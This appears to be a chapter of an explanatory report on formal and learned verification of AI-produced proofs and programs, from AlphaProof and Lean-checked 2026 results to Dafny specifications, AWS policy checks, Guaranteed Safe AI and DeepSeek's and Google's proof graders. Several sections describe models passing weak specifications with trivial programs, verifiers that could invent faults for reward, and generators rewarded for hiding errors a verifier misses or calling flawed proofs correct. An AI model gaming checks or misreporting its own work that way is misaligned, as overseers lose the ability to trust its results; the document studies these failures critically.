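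AlphaProof then searched for proofs one tactic at a time. A neural network took the current state of the proof (the known facts and the goals left to prove) and suggested several tactics. It also estimated how far the proof was from completion. Lean ran each tactic and returned either the new state or an error. The search built a tree of these states and spent more time on the promising branches, much as DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero explored moves in chess and Go. If a tactic split a goal into several cases, AlphaProof had to prove all of them.

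For each statement, AlphaProof could try to prove either the statement or its negation. Many of the translated statements were false, and a program that tried only to prove the statements would have wasted time on those. AlphaProof could instead learn from them by proving their negations.

The researchers trained the network on each proof or disproof that Lean accepted. This made the network more likely to suggest similar tactics and better at estimating how much of a proof remained. It then solved problems that had been out of reach, and those solutions became new training material. Lean kept false proofs out of this loop. A language model judging the proofs would have let some in, and the network could have learned to produce more of them.

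For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained further on each problem while trying to solve it. A language model wrote large numbers of variants of the problem, such as special cases, simpler versions, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof worked on these along with the original, so the network could learn from solving similar problems.

DeepMind tested the system on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a language model proposed candidates and AlphaProof tried to prove or refute them. The first problem, for instance, asks for every real number α such that, for every positive whole number *n*, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊*n*α⌋ is a multiple of *n*, where ⌊*x*⌋ means *x* rounded down. The correct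 answer is the even integers. "All integers" is a natural guess but is wrong, because α = 1 and *n* = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2.

AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. The two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, while contestants had nine hours for all six.

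### What Lean has checked since November 2026

AI systems now settle research problems that had been open for decades, and many of the results come with Lean proofs, but readers still have to find out which statement Lean checked. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, examined the Lean code that came with 290 of the theorems. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Three papers without Lean code have since been withdrawn because of a sign error, which is the kind of mistake Lean's kernel catches.

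The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In Mathlib's version, every zero has real part 1/2 except those at the negative even integers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), it came without a readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

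Here Lean checked the whole result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and two tools had confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis. The code also proves the corresponding statement for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. Finding the proof took months of work, but *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that checking it took 28 minutes with one independent kernel and a little over three minutes with con-leche, both on large computers. Mathematicians can therefore be sure of the result well before they understand the argument.

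**The exponent of matrix multiplication.** The usual way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about *n*^2.81 operations, and decades of work lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Any method must produce *n*² numbers, so the exponent cannot be below 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. OpenAI's model proved that it is 9/4, or 2.25.

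The upper bound in this result comes from a method that reaches exponent 9/4, which appeared in October. People have since proved it in several other ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives a concrete algorithm. The lower bound, released on 24 November, rules out any faster method. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) summarises the argument as a proof by contradiction. A faster method would make it possible to repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether a list contains repeated words, until they were smaller than another theorem allows.

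The Lean theorem states that the exponent is 9/4 over every field, which is any number system with the usual four operations. It covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, but not programs that divide. This matters little for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change it over infinite fields. The paper also gives a lower bound of *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for tables of a fixed size, which Lean has not checked. It exceeds *n*² only when *n* is above 16. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) rebuilt the part that Lean did cover, about 258,000 lines of code, and two kernels accepted it with only the three standard axioms.

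**The polynomial Hirsch conjecture.** A *polytope* is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that any two corners of a polytope are joined by a path of at most *n* − *d* edges, where *n* is the number of sides and *d* the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5%. Researchers then asked whether some polynomial in *n* and *d* always limits the distance.

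OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the proofs passed Lean. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepted the disproof because of the Lean certificate, without having read the argument. Nobody could check a counterexample directly by listing its corners and measuring the distances between them, because the smallest polytope in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an AI estimate that Huiberts cites. Lean can check a proof about such polytopes without constructing one.

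The result also affects the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best solution under many constraints. The textbook version moves from corner to corner of a polytope, and the result shows that it cannot be fast in every case. Practical programs use additional tricks, and Huiberts points to earlier work showing that one of them, slightly shifting the constraints, guarantees reasonable running times.

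**The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.** The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and mathematicians study similar spaces with more dimensions. Two spaces are *topologically* the same if a continuous, reversible map connects them, and *smoothly* the same if the map and its reverse also have no corners or kinks. The conjecture was that any smooth space topologically the same as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, OpenAI's model disproved it by constructing "exotic" spheres that are topologically but not smoothly the same as the ordinary one.

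Lean checked that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that this formal proof takes a different route from the lead paper. The formal proof tells the spheres apart by counting "monopoles", which are solutions to certain equations on the space, while the paper uses an algebraic tool called Khovanov homology. The Lean proof does not cover the paper's own route, the claim that infinitely many exotic spheres exist, or several related results. Kim Morrison, who helped develop the theory behind the paper's route, jokes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense", and has started a project to write a Lean proof of it.

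### What a failed search means

When a search ends without a proof, the statement may be false, the axioms may be too weak to settle it, or the proof may be too hard to find in the time available. An error in the formal wording can also turn a true statement into a false one. Xena gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. It omits the condition that the numbers be positive, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero refutes it. A system that looked only for a proof would search forever, though it could disprove the statement almost at once.

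Searching for a proof and a disproof at the same time works in principle whenever the axioms can settle the question. A proof is a finite piece of text, so a program could generate every possible text in order of length, have Lean check each one, and eventually reach a proof or disproof if one exists. But the number of texts grows exponentially with their length, so this could easily take longer than the age of the universe. Systems such as AlphaProof therefore use a trained network to guide the search.

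Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms. Gödel showed in 1931 that such statements exist for any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a program can list. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory can neither refute nor prove it. A proof checker can certify that a statement is independent of the axioms in this way, and *A formal proof of the independence of the continuum hypothesis* (Han and van Doorn, 2020) does so in Lean. But someone has to find the independence proof first, and that search can also fail.

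No program can sort every statement into these groups. A program that could decide whether any given statement has a proof could also predict whether any program P stops, by checking whether the statement "program P eventually stops" has a proof. If P stops, a record of its run is a proof. If P never stops, no proof exists, provided that the axioms do not prove falsehoods about programs. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can make this prediction for every P. If one could, it could be used to write a program that reads another program's text, predicts whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, this new program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction.

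Setting a time limit does not get around this. If a program could compute a maximum length for each statement's shortest proof, it could check every text up to that length and, if none was a proof, declare that no proof exists. It could then decide which statements have proofs, which is impossible, so no program can compute such a limit. Narrower areas can be easier. In the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, a known procedure proves or refutes every statement, so "no proof exists" is a reliable answer.

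Checks can also fail for reasons other than an error in the proof. When Sutherland ran the 175,187 files of the Riemann proof through another kernel, five hit its step limit, and all five passed with a higher limit. Two older kernels could not check the proof because they did not support one of its definitions.

Years of failed attempts had revealed little about the problems that were settled in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis was true and very hard to prove. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was false, and experts had disagreed about whether it was true. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls organising an online collaboration in 2010 that tried and failed both to prove and to disprove it. The search for faster matrix multiplication was stuck at an exponent of 2.371 for two different reasons. An exponent of 2 was impossible, while 2.25 was possible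 but nobody had found the method.

A failed search can still be weak evidence that a statement has no proof, if the system's success rate is known. Suppose half of 100 statements have proofs, and a system finds 80% of them. It proves 40 statements, and 10 of the remaining 60 have proofs that it missed, so a remaining statement has about a 17% chance of being provable. If the system finds only 10% of the proofs, it proves 5 statements, and 45 of the remaining 95 are provable. The chance is then about 47%, close to the original 50%. Researchers have to measure the success rate on problems whose answers they already know, because Lean's verdicts don't provide it, and the rate may not carry over to harder problems. AlphaProof found no proof for two of the 2024 Olympiad problems, both in combinatorics, although some student contestants solved each of them within hours.

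## Verified software and written rules: checking against a specification

A proof checker can verify programs as well as theorems, because "this program always gives the right output" is also a mathematical claim. *Formal verification* means proving such a claim by mechanical rules. Someone must first write a *specification*, a precise statement of the conditions the output must satisfy. The proof shows that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification matches what its author wanted.

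### Proving that a program sorts

A sorting program takes a list of numbers and returns the same numbers in increasing order. Here is a bad attempt in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, which requires every number in the output `b` to be no larger than the numbers after it. The program, between the curly brackets, ignores its input and returns an empty list. Dafny accepts the program because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order.

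The missing condition is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A *multiset* is a collection in which repeats matter but order does not. With this line added, Dafny rejects the program, because its output is empty even when the input is [3, 1, 2]. Comparing ordinary sets, which ignore repeats, would also rule out this program, but it would still allow one that turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2].

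Insertion sort meets both conditions. It sets aside the first number, sorts the rest of the list by the same method, and puts the number back just before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof starts with the insertion step. Everything before the inserted number is smaller and everything after it is at least as large, so an ordered list stays ordered. The step also adds one number and removes none. Therefore, if the program correctly sorts every list of a given length, it also sorts every list that is one number longer. Since an empty list is already sorted, the proof covers lists of every length, including those that nobody has tested.

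Dafny automates much of such a proof. The programmer adds hints, and Dafny passes the remaining claims to an *SMT solver*, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. If the solver shows that no input can break the specification, Dafny accepts the program. The solver sometimes fails to reach an answer for a correct program, so Dafny is not complete, but it is sound unless Dafny or the solver has a bug.

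Even the improved specification does not cover speed. A program that tries every ordering until it finds the right one would meet it, even though 20 numbers have more than two billion billion orderings.

### How well AI writes verified programs

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications to test whether language models can write programs and prove them correct. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a model writes a program from an ordinary description without a proof. The tasks come from programming exercises, the documentation of mathematical software and earlier verification benchmarks. For example, the specification for a program that adds two binary numbers requires the value of the output to equal the sum of the inputs.

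The researchers gave each model a specification and usually five attempts, and showed it the verifier's error messages after each failure. They also blocked known ways of cheating, such as replacing the specification with one that is always true. The main experiment used the languages Dafny, Lean and Verus, which verifies Rust programs.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
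|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% |

Bursuc and colleagues emphasize the figures in the last column, but someone using a single model would have done noticeably worse. Lean was the hardest language, partly because it automates less of the proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026) contrasts a "syntax barrier" in Dafny and Verus, where the model must write suitable hints for a solver, with a "search barrier" in Lean, where the model must find the proof.

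These models are now more than a year old, and progress has been fast. On an older test that supplies the program and asks only for the hints, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. In 2026 Claude wrote con-leche, the verified Lean kernel described in the previous section. However, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a standard test for verified code in Lean or Verus, which makes it hard to track progress from year to year.

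Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. If the sample is typical, about a quarter of the successes solved a different task from the one intended. In these cases the models gave trivial programs that met the specification as written, so they were not cheating.

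The problem can be much worse when a model also writes the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system in which a language model writes Dafny programs, this time using Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a set of 164 simple programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line, so they gave Dafny nothing to prove about their output. The system's instructions had led the model to write tests instead, which Dafny assumes will pass and does not check during verification. Acceptance mostly meant that the program was well formed and would eventually stop.

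Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that must link every program to a separate specification. Among its verified programs, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% failed on a set of programming-contest problems. If the tests and the software tools were correct, the specifications for the failing programs must have missed part of the task. Only 7.8% of all attempts on the contest problems succeeded from start to finish. The best earlier result the paper cites is 5.5%, from GPT-5.5 under different conditions.

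One of the paper's examples is a program that should return the largest number in a list. The specification requires only that the output is not negative, so a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes. One way to catch this is to turn the specification into a small program and run it on outputs known to be wrong, though this finds only the gaps that somebody thought to test. If the specification accepts 0 as the maximum of [5, 3, 7], it is too weak. A sorting specification that accepts an empty list as the sorted form of [3, 1, 2] is also too weak.

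### Amazon's checks on a written policy

Companies also have rules written in ordinary language, such as those on who qualifies for a loan or parental leave. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that compares a chatbot's answers with such rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes how the service works.

The company first uploads a document, such as a staff handbook. Language models extract variables and rules from it and write the rules in formal logic. The service scores how well the rules cover and match the document, and links each rule to the sentences it came from so that staff can review it. Staff then test the rules with sample questions and answers, and correct the rules before using them.

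Suppose the handbook gives parental leave to full-time employees who have worked there for more than 12 months. The service stores this as

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

where `=>` means "if the first part is true, so is the second". An employee tells the chatbot that they work full-time and joined 18 months ago, and asks whether they qualify for the leave. The chatbot answers yes. Several language models independently translate this exchange into two facts, `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and one claim, `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. An SMT solver then checks the claim against the facts and the rule, and returns VALID. There are seven possible verdicts:

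| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The facts and rules prove the answer | Full-time, 18 months: "You are eligible" |
| INVALID | The facts and rules contradict the answer | Full-time, 18 months: "You are not eligible" |
| SATISFIABLE | The answer could be true or false | 18 months, hours not stated: "You are eligible" |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The facts contradict each other or the rules, or the rules conflict | "I'm full-time and also part-time" |
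| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translating models disagree too much | One model records "2 years" as 2 and another as 24 |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or the rules exceed what the service can process | Rules with complicated arithmetic |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text does not fit the policy's variables | A question about the office canteen |

A SATISFIABLE result shows what information is missing. The service returns one situation in which the answer is true and another in which it is false, so the chatbot can ask whether the employee works full-time. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the service reports its findings but doesn't block answers, and that the software of the company using it decides whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask a question.

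AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) gives the same figure as "verification accuracy". Neither announcement describes the test questions or states how often the service accepts wrong answers. Taken literally, a program that accepted every answer would detect all the correct responses. "Up to" also suggests a best case. Customers therefore cannot use the figure to judge how far to trust a VALID verdict.

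### When the translation is wrong

AWS describes the solver's step as mathematically sound, but warns that the translation step "may contain errors" because language models do it. The guarantee therefore holds only if the translation is correct. If the service wrongly recorded 18 weeks of employment as `tenureMonths = 18`, the solver would correctly prove from that value that the employee is eligible, but the answer would be wrong. AWS advises customers to describe each variable in detail, including its units, and to set a minimum level of agreement among the translating models. Raising the minimum reduces mistakes but also produces fewer definite verdicts. Models that agree can still be wrong, because different models often make the same errors.

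The rule can also be wrong. Most readers would take the handbook to mean that *only* full-time employees with more than 12 months' service qualify. The formula makes those employees eligible but doesn't exclude anyone else. So if a chatbot tells someone with six months' service that they are eligible, the verdict is SATISFIABLE instead of INVALID. Catching this error would require a second rule that excludes everyone else.

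Other facts never reach the solver. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether it is genuine, the service might return VALID. It will probably list the fake note among the parts it did not translate, and software can check that list.

Mathematics has the same problem. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The claim "*n* − 5 is never negative" is false for *n* = 3, but if a translator declares *n* to be a natural number and uses this subtraction, Lean can prove the resulting statement in one step. The same convention can make a true statement false. For integers, (*n* − 1) + 1 equals *n*, but for Lean's natural numbers this fails at *n* = 0, where the result is 1. The version of Fermat's Last Theorem that did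 not exclude zero went wrong in a similar way.

A translator can also correct an argument without flagging the change. *LeanSide* (2026) translated students' written proofs into Lean, and experts judged separately whether the system's verdict on each proof was right and whether the Lean version preserved what the student had written. The distinction matters because 57 of the 137 proofs contained at least one wrong step. If the translator silently corrected such a step, Lean would accept a proof that the student never gave.

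No program can prove that a formal statement matches an informal one, because the informal one has no exact meaning to compare it with. Some methods can still catch mistakes. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translates each requirement several times and has a solver check whether the versions are equivalent. For example, in the requirement "stop the pump if the pressure is high or the door is open and the alarm is on", the alarm condition may apply to both cases or only to the open door. The solver can find a situation where the two readings give different results, such as high pressure with the alarm off, and a person can then say what should happen. This method fails if every translation contains the same mistake.

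Another option is to remove the language model from part of the translation. *AutoSpec* (2026) uses a conventional program to turn Rust code into Lean, because a language model might change what the code does. This is possible because code, unlike a handbook, has exact rules. For important theorems, people still compare the formal statement with the original, as they did for AlphaProof's Olympiad problems, or use a definition that many mathematicians have already examined, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

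### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed applying this approach to the behaviour of powerful AI systems. Testing can find dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out, so they want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee, as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear plants. The guarantee needs three parts. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, a *world model* predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action, and a *verifier* proves that the action meets the specification according to the model. The world model is needed because harm depends on what happens after the AI produces an output, whereas the specification for a sorting program concerns only the output itself.

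For a self-driving car, the specification could be a ranked set of rules about collisions and traffic law. The world model would describe the car's sensors, the road, the weather and how other drivers might behave. While the car drives, a monitor would check that the model's assumptions still hold, and a simpler backup system would take over if they did not.

The world model, the specification and the verifier can each be more or less rigorous. World models range from trained simulators that nobody can inspect, through models that experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people want. The strongest verifiers prove an upper limit on the probability of failure. Nobody has to understand how the AI works to get such a proof, because the verifier can check each proposed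 action separately.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The true probability may be higher, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

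### Can anyone specify the physical world?

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers formally verified software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. This showed that the program was free of certain internal errors, but not that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. By one estimate that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

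Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need measurements of the body's starting state that nobody can make. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes the related objection that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world.

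*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be reliable without being precise. A model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is enough for a proof that doesn't depend on the exact value. For a virus, one could check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a body. If none could, the virus could not infect anyone. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is the tradeoff for avoiding false acceptances. The test is a good answer to the demand for a full simulation, but it covers only one kind of harm. Dickson points out that a DNA sequence could also do damage if someone inserted it directly into human cells with a gene-editing tool.

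Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any AI that can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This reply is weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every way things could go wrong. People might also be unable to inspect the AI's model, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy may trade off against interpretability when the model includes human behaviour. Their more convincing point is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets other people examine them.

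Omohundro replied in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that are easy to verify. Another commenter objected that this works for a system's own behaviour but much less well for its effects on other systems. One can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is far harder to prove that it will never send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database.

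The specification has the same difficulty, because people disagree about what words such as "harm" cover. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of such a concept must be incomplete. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* largely avoids this problem by recommending the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, where unsafe states are easier to define. It concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots.

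ARIA, a British government research agency, started the £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme to put the proposal into practice, but has since narrowed the programme's aims. It cancelled a planned round of funding for physical applications and now concentrates on cybersecurity. Ammann (2026), in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the change to faster AI progress than expected and to fading hopes of an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only with such checks in place. These reasons do not show that world models failed, but the programme now focuses on the area where specifications are most exact. In an earlier American project, verified software components, including some on a helicopter that could carry a crew, withstood sustained attacks by security testers.

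Ammann expects that as AI finds more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people examine a specification by showing them edge cases, hidden assumptions and unwanted behaviour it would allow.

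## Models trained to judge mathematical arguments in ordinary language

Lean and Dafny can check an argument only after someone has written it in a formal language, but people write most arguments, even mathematical ones, in ordinary prose. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, point out that only a tiny share of the research literature exists in Lean, so a system that works only in Lean cannot use most known theorems. A *learned verifier* is a language model trained to read an argument in prose and judge whether it holds. It can read anything a person could, but it is not sound, so its value depends on how often it accepts a wrong argument.

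Comparing a final answer with a known one takes less work than judging the argument, but it misses bad reasoning. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. And when a problem asks for a proof, there may be no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained only to reach the right final answer still often write invalid proofs, and often judge invalid proofs to be valid even when the errors are obvious.

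### How DeepSeek trained a proof grader

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs. They had one of the company's models write solutions and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the solutions. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, one with sound logic but small errors or missing details scored 0.5, and one with a fatal error scored 0.

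The researchers then trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and give it a score. They used *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. If the experts' score was *s* and the verifier's was *s*′, the reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|. For example, giving 0.5 to a proof the experts had scored 0 earned a reward of 0.5.

This reward depended on the score and ignored the list of faults, so a verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0, invent the faults, and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, using verifier reports that mathematicians had graded. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's rating, so that inventing faults lowered the reward. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and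 the scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the second model produced those quality figures, they are only indirect evidence that the faults are real.

Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to rely less on human graders. They ran the verifier many times on each new proof, then used votes from the second check to accept or reject each report of a fault. If enough of the reports with the lowest score were accepted, the proof received that score. If no reported fault was accepted, it received a 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure completely replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks showed that its scores agreed well with those of experts.

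### Rewarding a model for admitting its errors

The verifier's scores then served as rewards for training a generator to write proofs. The researchers noticed that the generator could fix faults that the verifier pointed out, but when it had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. So they made it grade its own proof by the same rules, and rewarded it for both parts:

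reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-grade) × (quality of the written self-assessment).

The accuracy of the self-grade is again 1 minus its distance from the verifier's score. The table below applies the formula to several cases, assuming the written self-assessment gets full marks.

| Verifier's score | Generator's grade for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
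| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A correct proof gets the highest reward, and admitting that a proof is bad gets a higher reward than claiming it is good. But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which is the same as honesty only when the verifier is right. If the generator notices an error in its proof that the verifier misses, it gets the reward in the first row by hiding the error and the lower reward in the second row by admitting it. The generator's instructions include the warning "If you cheat, we will know", which is true only of errors the verifier can find.

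The finished model both writes and checks proofs. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, writing a report for each check. It then took the 64 best proofs so far, paired each with eight of its reports, favoring those that described faults, and wrote a revised proof from each proof-report pair. It repeated this process for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks.

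Mathematicians graded the model's proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is a gold-medal score. On the 2024 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. It fully solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems and made minor errors on the other. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. These human-graded results are better evidence than the paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, because DeepSeek's verifier graded that comparison and DeepSeek's generator had been trained to get high scores from it.

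### Aletheia and the problems it declined

Google DeepMind built Aletheia for research problems rather than contest problems, which have short solutions that use standard theorems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, which all run on the same Gemini model. A generator proposes a solution, a verifier examines it, and a reviser repairs the faults. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a solution or the system reaches a set limit. If it reaches the limit, the system can report that it found no solution.

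Using one model for all three jobs does little to separate generation from verification, and the small models that Jin and colleagues tested in a similar arrangement accepted most of their own wrong answers. But when Feng and colleagues showed their model its solution without the reasoning that had led to it, the model found flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that training may encourage a model to bluff when it has to produce an answer, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

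Aletheia answered 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems and earned 98.3% of the available marks on those 29, according to the paper's February 2026 version. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises and got more than 82% of those answers right. The paper also reports that Deep Think, the Gemini system without the three-part loop, used twice the computation but solved only 8 of 13 research problems that Aletheia had solved. That comparison favours Aletheia, because the researchers chose the 13 problems from its successes.

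First Proof is a more independent source of problems. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published ten questions from their own unpublished research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia, A and B, each on a different Gemini model. Both versions answered the same six problems and declined the other four. The organisers did not grade this first batch, so the verdicts below come from mathematicians whom the Google team consulted, some of them with ties to Google.

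| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Fatal flaw | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No answer | No answer |

Google's main result is six correct answers out of six attempted, counting the better solution to each problem. The researchers acknowledge that they used their own expertise to choose it. Version A alone was right on four of its six answers, and version B on five. The disagreement over Problem 8 was about how much detail a proof needs. None of the experts found an error in version B's argument, but most found parts of it sketchy.

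Declining was still informative. Version A failed to solve six of the ten problems and declined four of those. Version B failed to solve five and also declined four. It declined Problem 3 because Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reviewed every solution Aletheia had accepted as an additional filter, judged that solution to be wrong. First Proof has since become a formal benchmark, and *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes how its organisers tested and graded four systems themselves.

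### What experts found in the accepted Erdős solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. In December 2025, before First Proof, the Google team ran an earlier, weaker version of Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Feng and colleagues explain that they could not have read 700 solutions, so they relied on the verifier to filter them.

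Aletheia returned 212 solutions. The mathematicians set aside 12 as ambiguous and graded the other 200:

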